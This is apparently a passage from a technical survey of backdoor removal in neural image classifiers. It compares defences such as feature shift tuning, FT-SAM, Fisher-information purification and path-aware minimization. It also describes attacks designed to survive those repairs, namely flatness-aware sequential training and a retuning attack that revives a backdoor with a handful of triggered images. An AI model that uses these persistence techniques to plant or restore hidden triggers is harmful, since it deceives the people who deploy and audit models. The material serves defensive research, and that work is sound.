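FE-tuning forces the largest change in the features and removes far more of the backdoor than FT-init, but it costs about three points of clean accuracy because the classifier is stuck with random weights. Feature shift tuning lets the classifier learn, on condition that it stays unlike the original one. It solves

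minimise over θ and w: L_clean(θ, w) + α⟨w, w_orig⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_orig‖

θ stands for all the weights before the last layer, w_orig is the original last layer, and ⟨w, w_orig⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. α sets how strongly training pushes w away from w_orig. Without the condition on the norm ‖w‖, training could make the second term arbitrarily negative by increasing ‖w‖.

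The procedure is short:

1. Replace the last layer with random weights and keep the rest of the network.
2. Take a batch of clean images and compute the gradient of the clean loss for θ and w.
3. Add α·w_orig to the gradient for w, and take a step.
4. Rescale w to its original norm, and return to step 2.

The gradient of ⟨w, w_orig⟩ is w_orig, so each step subtracts a small fixed multiple of the old classifier from the new one. Min and colleagues would have preferred to push the triggered features away directly, but the defender has no triggered images to compute them from, so the old classifier serves as a stand-in.

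On CIFAR-10, with 2% of the training images set aside as clean data, ten epochs of this fine-tuning reduced average attack success from 87.8% to 0.5% over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. The worst case was Blended at 5% poisoning, which still worked 3.1% of the time. One of the attacks includes some triggered images with correct labels to mix triggered and clean features. Its success fell from 83% to 1.4%. With only 50 clean images, the method still kept overall attack success below 2%.

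The method lost more clean accuracy on a larger model. Min and colleagues tested it on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using a Swin Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. Attack success fell to 0.2%, but clean accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 79.7%. FT-init did nearly as well, with 1.9% attack success and 80.4% clean accuracy, so most of the benefit came from replacing the last layer rather than from pushing the new layer away from the old one.

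### Distance-driven detoxification

Wei and colleagues started from their plot. If the backdoor fails a little further from the starting weights, the defender can look for the most distant network that still handles clean data well:

maximise over θ: d(θ, θ_init), subject to L_clean(θ) ≤ ε

Fine-tuning normally keeps the distance d small, and ε is the highest clean loss the defender will accept. With cross-entropy loss, ε = 0.1 means that the network gives the correct label a probability of about 90% on average (a geometric mean, since the loss averages logarithms).

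This problem needs three changes before it is usable. A network that moves far in every weight, with only a few thousand images to hold it in place, will overfit them, so Wei and colleagues measure distance only on some of the weights, θ_s. In their experiments these are the linear layers. The network could also gain distance cheaply by multiplying its last layer by ten, which changes none of its decisions, so they hold the norm of θ_s fixed. And a strict limit on the loss is expensive to enforce during training, so they replace it with a penalty:

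minimise over θ: −d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ · max(0, L_clean(θ) − ε)

They used λ = 10 and ε = 0.1. While the clean loss is below 0.1, the penalty is zero and only the distance term acts, moving the linear layers away from their backdoored weights. When the loss rises above 0.1, the penalty trains the whole network to lower it, and the earlier layers adapt to the linear layers' new weights. After each gradient step, the algorithm rescales θ_s to the permitted norm, which makes this a form of projected gradient descent.

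On a ResNet, which has a single linear layer, the method is closer to feature shift tuning than the two descriptions suggest. When w and w_orig both have norm C,

‖w − w_orig‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_orig⟩

so maximising the distance is the same as minimising the inner product. The remaining differences are that feature shift tuning starts from a random last layer and always trains on the clean loss, while distance-driven detoxification ignores the clean loss whenever it is low enough.

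Wei and colleagues compared their method with eight others against seven attacks, using CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning and 2,500 clean images. The table shows averages over the attacks.

| Method | Approach | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 91.0% | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning | clean loss only | 92.1% | 38.9% |
| Fine-pruning | pruning, then fine-tuning | 91.8% | 52.3% |
| ANP | pruning | 90.7% | 32.8% |
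| NAD | fine-tuning guided by a teacher network | 91.8% | 37.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | reconstructing a trigger and training against it | 90.6% | 30.0% |
| i-BAU | training against reconstructed triggers | 87.5% | 19.5% |
| SAU | training against reconstructed triggers | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| FT-SAM | fine-tuning toward flat minima | 92.5% | 3.9% |
| Distance-driven detoxification | | 91.9% | 0.5% |

The new method had the lowest attack success rate on four of the seven attacks, and its rate never exceeded 1.3%. Only SAU came close on average, and it was two points less accurate. Average clean accuracy was higher than with no repair, but this is a little misleading because the gain comes from three networks whose backdoors had damaged their accuracy. On the other four, the repair lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

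The poisoning rate made little difference. Wei and colleagues tried three attacks at rates from 1% to 50%, and attack success stayed at or below 2.1%. The method also worked when they replaced the real clean images with 2,500 images from a generative model, which matters to a defender who has no trustworthy data.

Choosing λ is a harder problem. Raising it from 10 to 40 improved clean accuracy against the Blended attack from 92.3% to 92.8%, but raised attack success from 0.2% to 23%. A defender sees only the change in clean accuracy, and would conclude that 40 was the better setting. The threshold ε is safer because average attack success stayed below 1% at every value from 0 to 0.5.

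### Seeking a barrier instead of a distance

An earlier method used the loss landscape to choose where to move the weights. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied networks that rely on a shortcut in the training data, such as the background of a photograph instead of the object. They created a shortcut by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the class. A network trained on these images learns to classify them by the box's position. This resembles a backdoor, except that the box indicates the correct label for every class, while a trigger leads to the attacker's label.

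They conjecture that if two trained networks have a loss barrier on the straight line between their weights, even after reordering the neurons to match, then the networks rely on different cues. Their fine-tuning experiments fit this. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large one, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box, but when there was little clean data it also lost much of its accuracy, because the training was close to starting from scratch.

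Connectivity-based fine-tuning tries to create the barrier deliberately. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_clean(θ) + L_barrier + (1/K) · L_invariance

The first part is ordinary fine-tuning on images without the cue. For the second, the algorithm picks a random point on the line between the current network and the original, usually near the middle, and measures the loss there on images with the cue. L_barrier is the gap between that loss and a target of 1, so training raises the loss in the middle of the line to about 1. The third part penalises the squared distance between each class's average features with the cue and its average features without it, for all K classes.

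Lubana and colleagues tested the method with 2,500 clean images on a network trained on a dataset in which 60% of the pictures contained the box. The last column shows how often the network predicted the class indicated by the box when the box appeared in an unrelated picture. Chance is 10%.

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Box on an unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
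| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

The fine-tuned network follows the box even when that gives the wrong answer, while the repaired network ignores it and loses less than two points of accuracy on images without a box. Results on CIFAR-100 were weaker. When 90% of the training images carried the cue, the repaired network still followed it on 46% of unrelated pictures.

A backdoor defender cannot use this method unmodified, because the second and third parts of the loss need images that contain the cue. Feature shift tuning and distance-driven detoxification need only clean images, but they don't directly measure whether the network still responds to the trigger.

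### Does distance remove the backdoor?

Taken literally, the assumption behind these methods is false, because reordering a network's neurons can move its weights far from the original without changing its behavior, including the backdoor. Suppose a defender reorders the features that enter the last layer and makes the matching change in the layer before. The last layer keeps its norm, the clean loss does not change, and the distance from the original weights can be large, so the network meets every condition that Wei and colleagues set while keeping its backdoor. A method that looks for a barrier does not exclude this network either, since there is often a barrier between a reordered copy and the original. That is why Lubana and colleagues' conjecture requires matching the neurons first. Peng and colleagues later used reordered copies in their own repair method.

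Gradient descent is unlikely to stumble on such a copy, so the example does not explain any of the results above. It does show that they depend on the direction in which training moves the weights. Wei and colleagues' own analysis points the same way. They assume that the backdoored weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, and approximate the rise along their line as

L_bd(θ(t)) − L_bd(θ_init) ≈ (t²/2) · vᵀHv, where v = θ_ft − θ_init

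H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the backdoor loss curves in each direction. At a minimum of the backdoor loss, the right-hand side cannot be negative, but it can be zero. Moving further in a flat direction doesn't change the backdoor loss while the approximation holds. An attacker can exploit this by training the backdoor into a flatter region, although distance-driven detoxification kept attack success below 3% when Wei and colleagues tried this attack.

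Min and colleagues found that feature shift tuning failed on a VGG network, whose classifier has several linear layers, when they displaced only the last linear layer. Displacing all the linear layers brought the average attack success rate below 5%.

Pushing the weights harder away from the backdoored model does help when the push is applied to the right layers. In Min and colleagues' tests on BadNets and Blended, raising α from 0 to 0.1 brought attack success below 5%, and lowering λ had a similar effect in Wei and colleagues' tests. These results are the best evidence that distance helps, because only the strength of the push changes. They support a narrower claim than the original assumption, which is that moving the final classifier away from its backdoored weights, while clean data retrains the features it uses, usually stops the trigger from producing the attacker's label.

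A network can also stop giving the attacker's label without losing the backdoor. When Lubana and colleagues left out the invariance term, some networks crossed the barrier and then used the cue in reverse. In one test, the cue was a picture of clothing attached to each photograph. One network classified 71% of images correctly without the cue and only 20% with it, even though the cue pointed to the right answer. A backdoored network that changed in this way could have an attack success rate near zero and still misclassify most triggered images. The main results for feature shift tuning and distance-driven detoxification don't rule this out, because they give attack success and clean accuracy but not accuracy on triggered images. Wei and colleagues do show, for the BadNets patch, that the features of triggered images return to the clusters of their true classes. Even a network that labels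 triggered images correctly may return to its old behaviour after a few more training steps, and a retuning attack does restore the backdoor after feature shift tuning.

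## Fine-tuning toward flat minima, and attacks made to survive it

Feature shift tuning and distance-driven detoxification push the weights away from the backdoored network without a particular target. Other methods aim for a flat minimum, a set of weights around which the loss stays low in every direction. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, claiming that backdoored networks sit in sharper minima than clean ones and that moving a network to a flatter minimum removes the backdoor.

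### Are backdoored networks sharper?

Sharpness is how fast the loss rises around a set of weights. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, use a standard definition:

S(θ) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v) − L(θ)

Here v is a change to the weights and ρ is the largest change allowed. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the loss rises by roughly ½vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The loss rises fastest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and a step of length ρ in that direction raises it by about ½λ_maxρ².

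Karim and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and calculated the Hessian of the loss on clean images only. λ_max was about 20 for a network without a backdoor and 616 for one with a Trojan backdoor, whose trigger the attacker designs to excite chosen neurons. At ρ = 0.05, the loss rises by about 0.03 around the first network and 0.77 around the second.

They then fine-tuned the backdoored networks on about 500 clean images. Each cell in the table gives λ_max followed by attack success rate.

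| Network | BadNets | Blended | Trojan | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 574 / 100% | 716 / 100% | 616 / 100% | 564 / 100% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 4.4 / 4.9% | 4.7 / 4.8% | 3.4 / 3.8% | 2.3 / 4.7% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 556 / 98% | 542 / 97% | 613 / 96% | 447 / 94% |
| Last layer, natural gradient | 2.8 / 1.9% | 2.4 / 0.4% | 2.7 / 2.6% | 1.2 / 1.2% |

Sharpness and attack success fall together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. The repaired networks are flatter than the network that never had a backdoor, so the repair did more than undo the effect of poisoning on curvature. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss also shrinks as a network becomes more confident in correct answers, whether or not the backdoor remains. λ_max also depends partly on how the weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten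 and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the Hessian but leaves every output the same.

Karim and colleagues argue that a backdoor makes a minimum sharper because the network has to fit two kinds of data, and because a small trigger must produce a large change in its output. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) adds a theorem that gives a higher upper bound on the curvature of the loss for a backdoored network than for a clean one. A higher upper bound allows a sharper minimum but does not guarantee that training will end in one, so the claim still depends on the measurements.

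### FT-SAM

FT-SAM doesn't measure curvature at all. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), fine-tune the suspect network with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing optimizer that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. The objective is

minimise over w: max over ε of L_clean(w + ε), subject to ‖T_w⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

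T_w is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. It lets large weights change more than small ones. One update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the clean loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to an approximation of the worst nearby point, w + ε, where ε = ρT_w²g / ‖T_w g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

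Because T_w is squared, step 2 moves a weight of 1 a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient.

Plain fine-tuning stalls because the gradient of the loss on clean data is close to zero at the backdoored weights w. At the perturbed weights w + ε, the loss is higher and the gradient is large enough to move the weights.

Zhu and colleagues explain FT-SAM's effect on backdoors by its effect on the size of the weights. For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, they measured how much its activation changed when they added the trigger to an image. In all ten attacks they tried, neurons that responded more to the trigger tended to have larger weight norms. Plain fine-tuning hardly changed these norms, while FT-SAM reduced them, especially in the neurons that responded most to the trigger. The gradients were consistent with this explanation. They were small and similar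 for all neurons under plain fine-tuning, but under FT-SAM they were larger for the neurons tied to the backdoor.

With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images and 10% poisoning, FT-SAM cut average attack success over the ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning left it at 38.8%. Average clean accuracy rose slightly, again because it recovered in networks that had been damaged by their backdoors, here two of the ten. In the other eight, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.9. With 500 images, attack success stayed below 5% for every attack. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success fell from 89.6% to 1.2%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 56.4% to 52.2%.

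The defender has to choose ρ. Zhu and colleagues used 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny ImageNet, and found that results varied little over a wide range of values. But small values could leave a backdoor in place, especially with the Blended attack.

Their results for plain fine-tuning differ from those of Karim and colleagues. Both groups fine-tuned all layers for 100 epochs on about 500 images at a learning rate of 0.01, but the Blended attack still worked 88% of the time in one case and 5% in the other. The source of the clean images may again be the reason, since Zhu and colleagues took theirs from the training set. Fine-tuning changed the other network much more, lowering its clean accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 1.4.

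### Using curvature in the update

Natural gradient fine-tuning, the method Karim and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes only the last layer. Its update is

θ ← θ − αF⁻¹∇L

where α is the learning rate and F is the Fisher information matrix, which averages the following product over the clean images:

∇log p(y|x, θ) · (∇log p(y|x, θ))ᵀ

F measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to each change in the weights. Ordinary gradient descent steps in the direction that reduces the loss most for a given size of change in the weights. The natural gradient instead fixes the size of the change in the predictions, so it takes shorter steps in directions where the predictions are sensitive and longer ones elsewhere.

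Restricting the update to one layer keeps F manageable. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 5,120 weights, so F has about 26 million entries, compared with more than 100 trillion for the whole network. The formula still can't be used exactly as written, because F is an average over 500 images, so its rank is at most 500 and it has no inverse. An implementation has to approximate the inverse or add something to F's diagonal.

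A second term protects clean accuracy:

(η/2) Σ F̄_i (θ_i − θ_orig,i)²

F̄_i is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, computed once at the original weights on clean images. The penalty for changing a weight is large if clean predictions depend on it and small if they don't. Without this term, the repaired networks were up to 1.2 points less accurate in most tests.

Over 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, the natural gradient method reduced attack success by an average of 95 percentage points and clean accuracy by 3.3 points. It took 38 seconds. Fine-tuning the whole network took 78 seconds and reduced attack success by 92.6 points and clean accuracy by 6.0. The natural gradient method did worst against a composite backdoor, which still worked 25% of the time. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy by 3.9 points.

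With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, which is a convex problem and has no bad local minima. Getting stuck in such minima therefore cannot be why ordinary gradient descent fails on the last layer, as Karim and colleagues say. Slow progress is a better explanation. When they ran ordinary training for 2,500 epochs instead of 100, the success rate of the Blended attack fell from 97% to 7%, although BadNets still worked 82% of the time. Min and colleagues' linear probing also removed backdoors at this poisoning rate. The natural gradient's advantage may be mostly speed.

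Fisher-information purification, from the 2024 paper, penalises sharpness directly. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is expensive to compute at every step, so Karim and colleagues replace it in two moves. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, so λ_max is at most their sum, the trace of H. They then approximate that trace by the trace of F, which is the average squared length of the gradient of log p(y|x, θ). The objective becomes

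minimise over θ: L_clean(θ) + η_F Tr(F) + (η_r/2) Σ F̄_i (θ_i − θ_orig,i)²

The fast version factors each layer's weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, freezes U and V, and trains only the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. For a convolutional layer with 819,200 weights, this leaves 256 numbers to train.

On CIFAR-10, Fisher-information purification reduced attack success by an average of 96 points over 14 attacks and clean accuracy by 2.3 points, about half the accuracy that FT-SAM lost on the same networks. It took 21 seconds, plus about 4 for the factorisation, while training all the weights with the same objective took 92 seconds and gave similar results. It also worked on a translation model, where the BLEU score for ordinary translations, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell only from 27.0 to 26.6.

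To test how much of this comes from flatness, Karim and colleagues removed the Tr(F) term and ran eight attacks again. Attack success rose only from between 0.1% and 2.6% to between 2.7% and 6.4%. Fine-tuning the singular values on clean images therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success, and the sharpness penalty removed the last few points.

Low attack success also overstates the repair for some triggers, because the network still mislabels many of the triggered images. After Fisher-information purification, the network gave the correct label to 87% of images with the BadNets trigger but only 55% of those with the SIG ripple. FT-SAM reached a similar 58% on SIG.

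The figures in the two papers also need independent checking. For the four attacks in the table above, the 2024 paper's λ_max and attack success figures for Fisher-information purification are identical to the 2023 paper's figures for natural gradient fine-tuning. In nine tests at high poisoning rates, the 2024 paper's results for the defence AWM are identical to the 2023 paper's results for the pruning defence ANP. Different methods are very unlikely to agree so exactly, so some of these figures are probably mislabelled.

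### Backdoors trained into flat regions

If backdoors always produced sharp minima, an attacker who trained the network toward a flatter minimum would weaken the attack. Karim and colleagues tested this in 2024 by adding a sharpness penalty to the attacker's training. As they strengthened the penalty, the BadNets attack's success rate before any repair fell from 100% to 76%. Fisher-information purification then reduced it to 7%. On this evidence, an attacker can only get a flatter minimum by making the backdoor less reliable.

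Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, found no such trade-off. Their attacker controls all of training, which has two stages. The first uses SAM to learn the ordinary task and the backdoor together, so that both should survive small changes to the weights. The second imitates the defence by continuing to train on clean images while keeping the network close to its backdoored state. One version keeps it close with the same kind of penalty that Karim and colleagues use to protect clean accuracy, but computes each weight's importance on data that include triggered images, so the penalty also protects the backdoor.

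Pham and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM and the teacher-guided method NAD on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The defences mostly worked against ordinary backdoors, although Blended still succeeded 33% of the time after FT-SAM. When the backdoors were implanted with the new training method, BadNets and Blended succeeded almost every time after each defence, and SIG succeeded at least 96% of the time. Fine-tuning for 200 epochs didn't help. The backdoored networks were no less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. Results on traffic signs were similar.

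The results were less clear on ImageNet-10, a set of about 10,000 photographs in ten classes. FT-SAM left attack success between 36% and 88%, depending on the trigger and the version of the attack. It also cut the accuracy of the ordinary BadNets network from 90% to 37%, so these settings were a poor test of whether FT-SAM can repair a network and leave it usable.

The most informative experiment separates the two stages. The table shows BadNets success on CIFAR-10 after each defence.

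| How the attacker trained the network | Fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| SAM only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Rehearsal stage only | 41% | 80% | 6.1% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training with SAM let the backdoor survive FT-SAM but almost no other defence. The rehearsal stage weakened the other two defences, but FT-SAM still removed most of the backdoor. Pham and colleagues suggest that ordinary training produces backdoor neurons with large weights, which FT-SAM shrinks. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' account and would explain why FT-SAM has little left to shrink if the attacker has already trained with SAM.

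An approximation in Pham and colleagues' paper shows why the combination is stronger. Let θ_b be the backdoored weights and θ_ft the weights after the defender's fine-tuning. If the backdoored network is at a minimum of the loss on clean and triggered images together, then approximately

L(θ_ft) − L(θ_b) ≤ ½λ_max‖θ_ft − θ_b‖²

Here λ_max is that of the joint loss, while Karim and colleagues measured it for the clean loss alone. SAM is meant to make λ_max small. The rehearsal stage makes the distance small, because fine-tuning gradients are weak when a network already fits clean data. Pham and colleagues measured these gradients and found them much smaller early in fine-tuning than for an ordinary backdoored network. They did not report an eigenvalue, but inferred the flatness from their use of SAM and from the low loss on straight lines between networks.

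Their test of FT-SAM was probably weaker than the original. They set the radius ρ to 0.05 for both the attacker and the defender, while Zhu and colleagues used 2 on the same dataset. The two values are directly comparable only if both groups scaled the perturbation by the size of the weights. Still, a defender who searches no further than the attacker did is likely to find a flat region and stay in it. A larger radius might reach past the edge of that region, but with some loss of clean accuracy. Nobody has reported that test on these networks.

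He and colleagues studied an attacker who can alter training images but can't control how the victim trains on them. Such an attacker usually designs the poisoned images on one trained network, and the attack may fail on another. Their method designs the images so that the backdoor works even on the network, within a small distance of that one, where it is weakest. The aim is for the backdoor to survive training from scratch with unknown settings, and their main experiments don't test any repair of a finished network.

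They tested victims who trained in different ways. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the sharpness-aware attack succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 92% for the attack it builds on. When the victim trained with SAM, which looks for a flat minimum, the rates fell to 85% and 80%. SAM therefore gave the victim little protection, even against the attack that was not designed around sharpness. Mix-Up, which trains on blends of pairs of images, weakened the attacks more, to 77% and 70%.

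Sharpness is best understood as a property of backdoors planted by ordinary training, not a requirement for all backdoors. The evidence is incomplete, since Pham and colleagues did not test natural gradient fine-tuning or Fisher-information purification. Distance-driven detoxification also held up when Wei and colleagues tried it against a backdoor trained for flatness. Still, a low λ_max cannot certify that a network is clean, and FT-SAM can fail even without a sophisticated attacker. An honest developer could produce the "SAM only" network in the table by training with SAM on a dataset that someone else had poisoned.

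## The retuning test and path-aware minimization

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger has stopped working, but not how much of the backdoor remains in the weights. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to restore the backdoor in repaired models in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. It returned within five epochs after nearly every repair they tested, including feature shift tuning, which came from the same group a year earlier.

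### The retuning attack

The retuning attack trains a purified network a little further on a small set of images, a few of which carry the trigger and the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, the set has 1,000 images and training lasts five epochs. The set includes one triggered image for Blended, two for the label-consistent attack, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. The rest are clean training images, which keep clean accuracy from falling. In the Blended test, the network trains on a single triggered image five times, whereas the attacker needed 2,500 triggered images to plant the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 5%.

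The retuning test uses so few triggered images because any network will learn a backdoor from enough of them. Ten BadNets images would have raised a clean network's attack success rate considerably, so Min and colleagues used five. If a purified network learns the backdoor from images that have almost no effect on a clean network, part of the backdoor must have survived the purification.

Using this as a real attack requires access to the weights or to the data of a later training run. That is plausible, because people often fine-tune a purified model for their own task, and a few triggered images in their data could be enough.

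Min and colleagues compared the purified networks with two controls. One is a network that never had a backdoor, which shows how much a network can learn from the retuning images alone. The other is exact purification, in which a defender who knows the true trigger adds it to 10% of the clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the backdoored network on the whole set for 20 epochs. No real defender can do this, but it shows whether a network that once had a backdoor can resist retuning at all.

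The table gives averages over the four attacks for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. BTI-DBF, in the last row, fine-tunes the network on an estimate of the trigger.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success before retuning | Attack success after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP (pruning) | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
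| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature shift tuning | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Before retuning, a network purified by feature shift tuning has the same attack success rate as one that never had a backdoor, but afterwards its rate is 91 points higher. Across the settings they tried, Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for feature shift tuning, while exact purification stayed near 2%. They tried a range of pruning thresholds for ANP and kept the best outcome, so poor settings don't explain its result. They gave FT-SAM less favorable settings, using a search radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, half of what its designers had used.

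A few repairs survived retuning. At 1% poisoning, the Blended attack's success rate was only 0.8% after ANP and retuning, lower than on the clean network. On a 50-layer ResNet, the label-consistent attack recovered to only 18% after FT-SAM and 24% after I-BAU. Min and colleagues don't explain these results, which show that recovery depends on the attack and the network as well as on the repair.

Exact purification is also a slightly odd standard. It trains the network to give triggered images their correct labels, so the network may have learned to ignore the trigger, which is different from never having learned about it. In three of the four CIFAR-10 settings, exact purification resisted retuning a little better than the clean network did, which hints at this difference. A purified network could therefore pass the test either by losing its trigger-related features or by learning a strong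 association between the trigger and correct labels. Only the first is removal in the strict sense, though a defender may not care which one happened.

Min and colleagues also found that an attacker who cannot change the weights can revive the backdoor using only queries, raising attack success by 66 percentage points on average. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites their findings as a reason to consider post-purification robustness alongside the usual scores.

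### Where the purified networks lie

To find out why exact purification lasts when the other repairs don't, Min and colleagues drew a straight line from the backdoored network W₀, at t = 0, to each purified network W₁, at t = 1. At each point they measured the backdoor error, the share of triggered test images on which the attack fails. The error is near zero at t = 0 and near 100% at t = 1. They call this rise a barrier and conclude that the backdoored and purified networks lie in separate basins.

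This first conclusion is weaker than it seems. With one end of the path near 0% and the other near 100%, the barrier formula given earlier yields about 50 points for any repair that lowers attack success, however little it moves the weights. When Min and colleagues measured the error on clean images instead, they found almost no barrier. A purified network can therefore share the backdoored network's basin when tested on clean images but not when tested on triggered ones.

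The point where the backdoor comes back is more informative. On the path from the purified network to the backdoored one, attack success for the ordinary repairs is above 20% once the backdoored network supplies more than half of the weight. For exact purification, it is still at most 2% at that point, and it stays low until the backdoored network supplies more than 80% of the weight. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early, just outside the region where the backdoor works, so a few steps of retuning can push the network back in.

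They also drew lines from the exactly purified network to the other purified ones, and the attack failed along the whole of each line. The ordinary repairs had apparently reached the same region as exact purification but had not gone as far into it.

The lines can't fully establish this, because t is a fraction and not a length. Suppose the backdoor works out to a distance r from W₀ in the direction of W₁. Then it returns at

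t* = r / ‖W₁ − W₀‖

A small t* can mean that the purified network has moved a long way from W₀, or that the backdoor fails quickly in the direction the network moved. Min and colleagues favour the first explanation, but training on the true trigger could just as well make the backdoor fail quickly, since its gradient points directly away from the backdoor. In either case, the network has to move most of the way back to W₀ before the trigger works again.

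### Estimating the trigger with BTI-DBF

A defender who wants to imitate exact purification needs triggered images and has to estimate them from the suspect network. Earlier trigger inversion methods are slow because they try every class as the possible target, and they assume a particular form for the trigger. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents BTI-DBF, a method that starts from the clean images the defender already has. It first identifies which of the network's features matter for ordinary classification, then searches for an image change that affects the others.

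Let h(x) be the features that the network computes from an image x, and let c be the final layers that turn features into a prediction. The first step trains a mask m, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature:

minimise over m: L(c(h(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(c(h(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and y is the correct label. The first term is low if the features that the mask keeps are enough to classify the image. The second term has a minus sign, so it is low when the discarded features lead to a wrong classification. BTI-DBF treats the discarded features as likely to contain the backdoor.

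The second step trains a generator G, a network that takes a clean image and returns an altered one:

minimise over G: ‖(h(x) − h(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(h(x) − h(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖, subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ

The altered image should have nearly the same ordinary features as the original but differ greatly in the remaining features, while the limit τ keeps the visible change small. If the mask is right, the generator produces images that set off the backdoor.

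To repair the network, Xu and colleagues fine-tune it on clean and generated images, both with correct labels, and add a loss term that pulls the features of each pair together. They then retrain the generator on the partly repaired network and repeat. On CIFAR-10, this repetition reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack from 22% to 1.4% and that of the Blended attack from 32% to 7.9%.

With 5% of the clean training data, the inversion took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a third of the time taken by the fastest competing method. Xu and colleagues found that the generated images indicated the attacker's real target label in all 50 trials for five of six attacks, and in 98% of trials for the sixth. Without the mask, the rate fell to between 22% and 68%.

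Later work found weaknesses in both steps. *BAN* (2024) points out that nothing in the first formula limits the size of the mask, which can end up as all ones. Then no features are left outside the mask, the second term of the generator's objective vanishes, and the generator can best meet its objective by leaving the image unchanged. According to *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovers the BadNets patch well, but its Blended pattern looks very different from the real one. *Checkerboard* (2026) tests a trigger that covers the whole image. The network classified BTI-DBF's generated images almost evenly across the classes, so the generator had found no target label.

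The estimated trigger does not protect the network from retuning, even when it is good enough to bring attack success below 2%, as in Min and colleagues' tests. They attribute this to the parts of the backdoor that the estimate misses.

### Path-aware minimization, step by step

Path-aware minimization (PAM) uses the estimated triggers from BTI-DBF but changes where the training measures its gradient. Its objective is

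minimise over W: L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖)

where W₀ is the backdoored network, W is the network under repair and ρ is a step length. L is the loss on clean images and estimated triggered images, all with correct labels. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Use BTI-DBF to make estimated triggered images, give them their correct labels and mix them with the clean images.
2. Start with W equal to W₀.
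3. Draw a batch from the mixed set.
4. Compute the difference d = W₀ − W, which points back towards the backdoored network.
5. Take a step of length ρ in that direction to reach W̃ = W + ρd/‖d‖.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss at W̃.
7. Return to W, apply that gradient there, and go back to step 3.

Ordinary fine-tuning on estimated triggers stalls once the network correctly labels inputs that contain them. PAM takes its gradient at W̃, which is closer to the backdoored network W₀. The trigger may still work there, so the gradient keeps pushing W away from W₀. If the estimated trigger works at distances up to r from W₀, ordinary fine-tuning can stop just beyond r. PAM can keep moving W until it is about r + ρ from W₀, because the trigger still works at W̃ until then.

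On the first pass, W equals W₀, so d is zero and step 5 divides zero by zero. An implementation has to begin with an ordinary step or add a small constant to avoid this. While W is less than ρ away from W₀, step 5 also overshoots, placing W̃ on the far side of the backdoored network instead of between the two networks.

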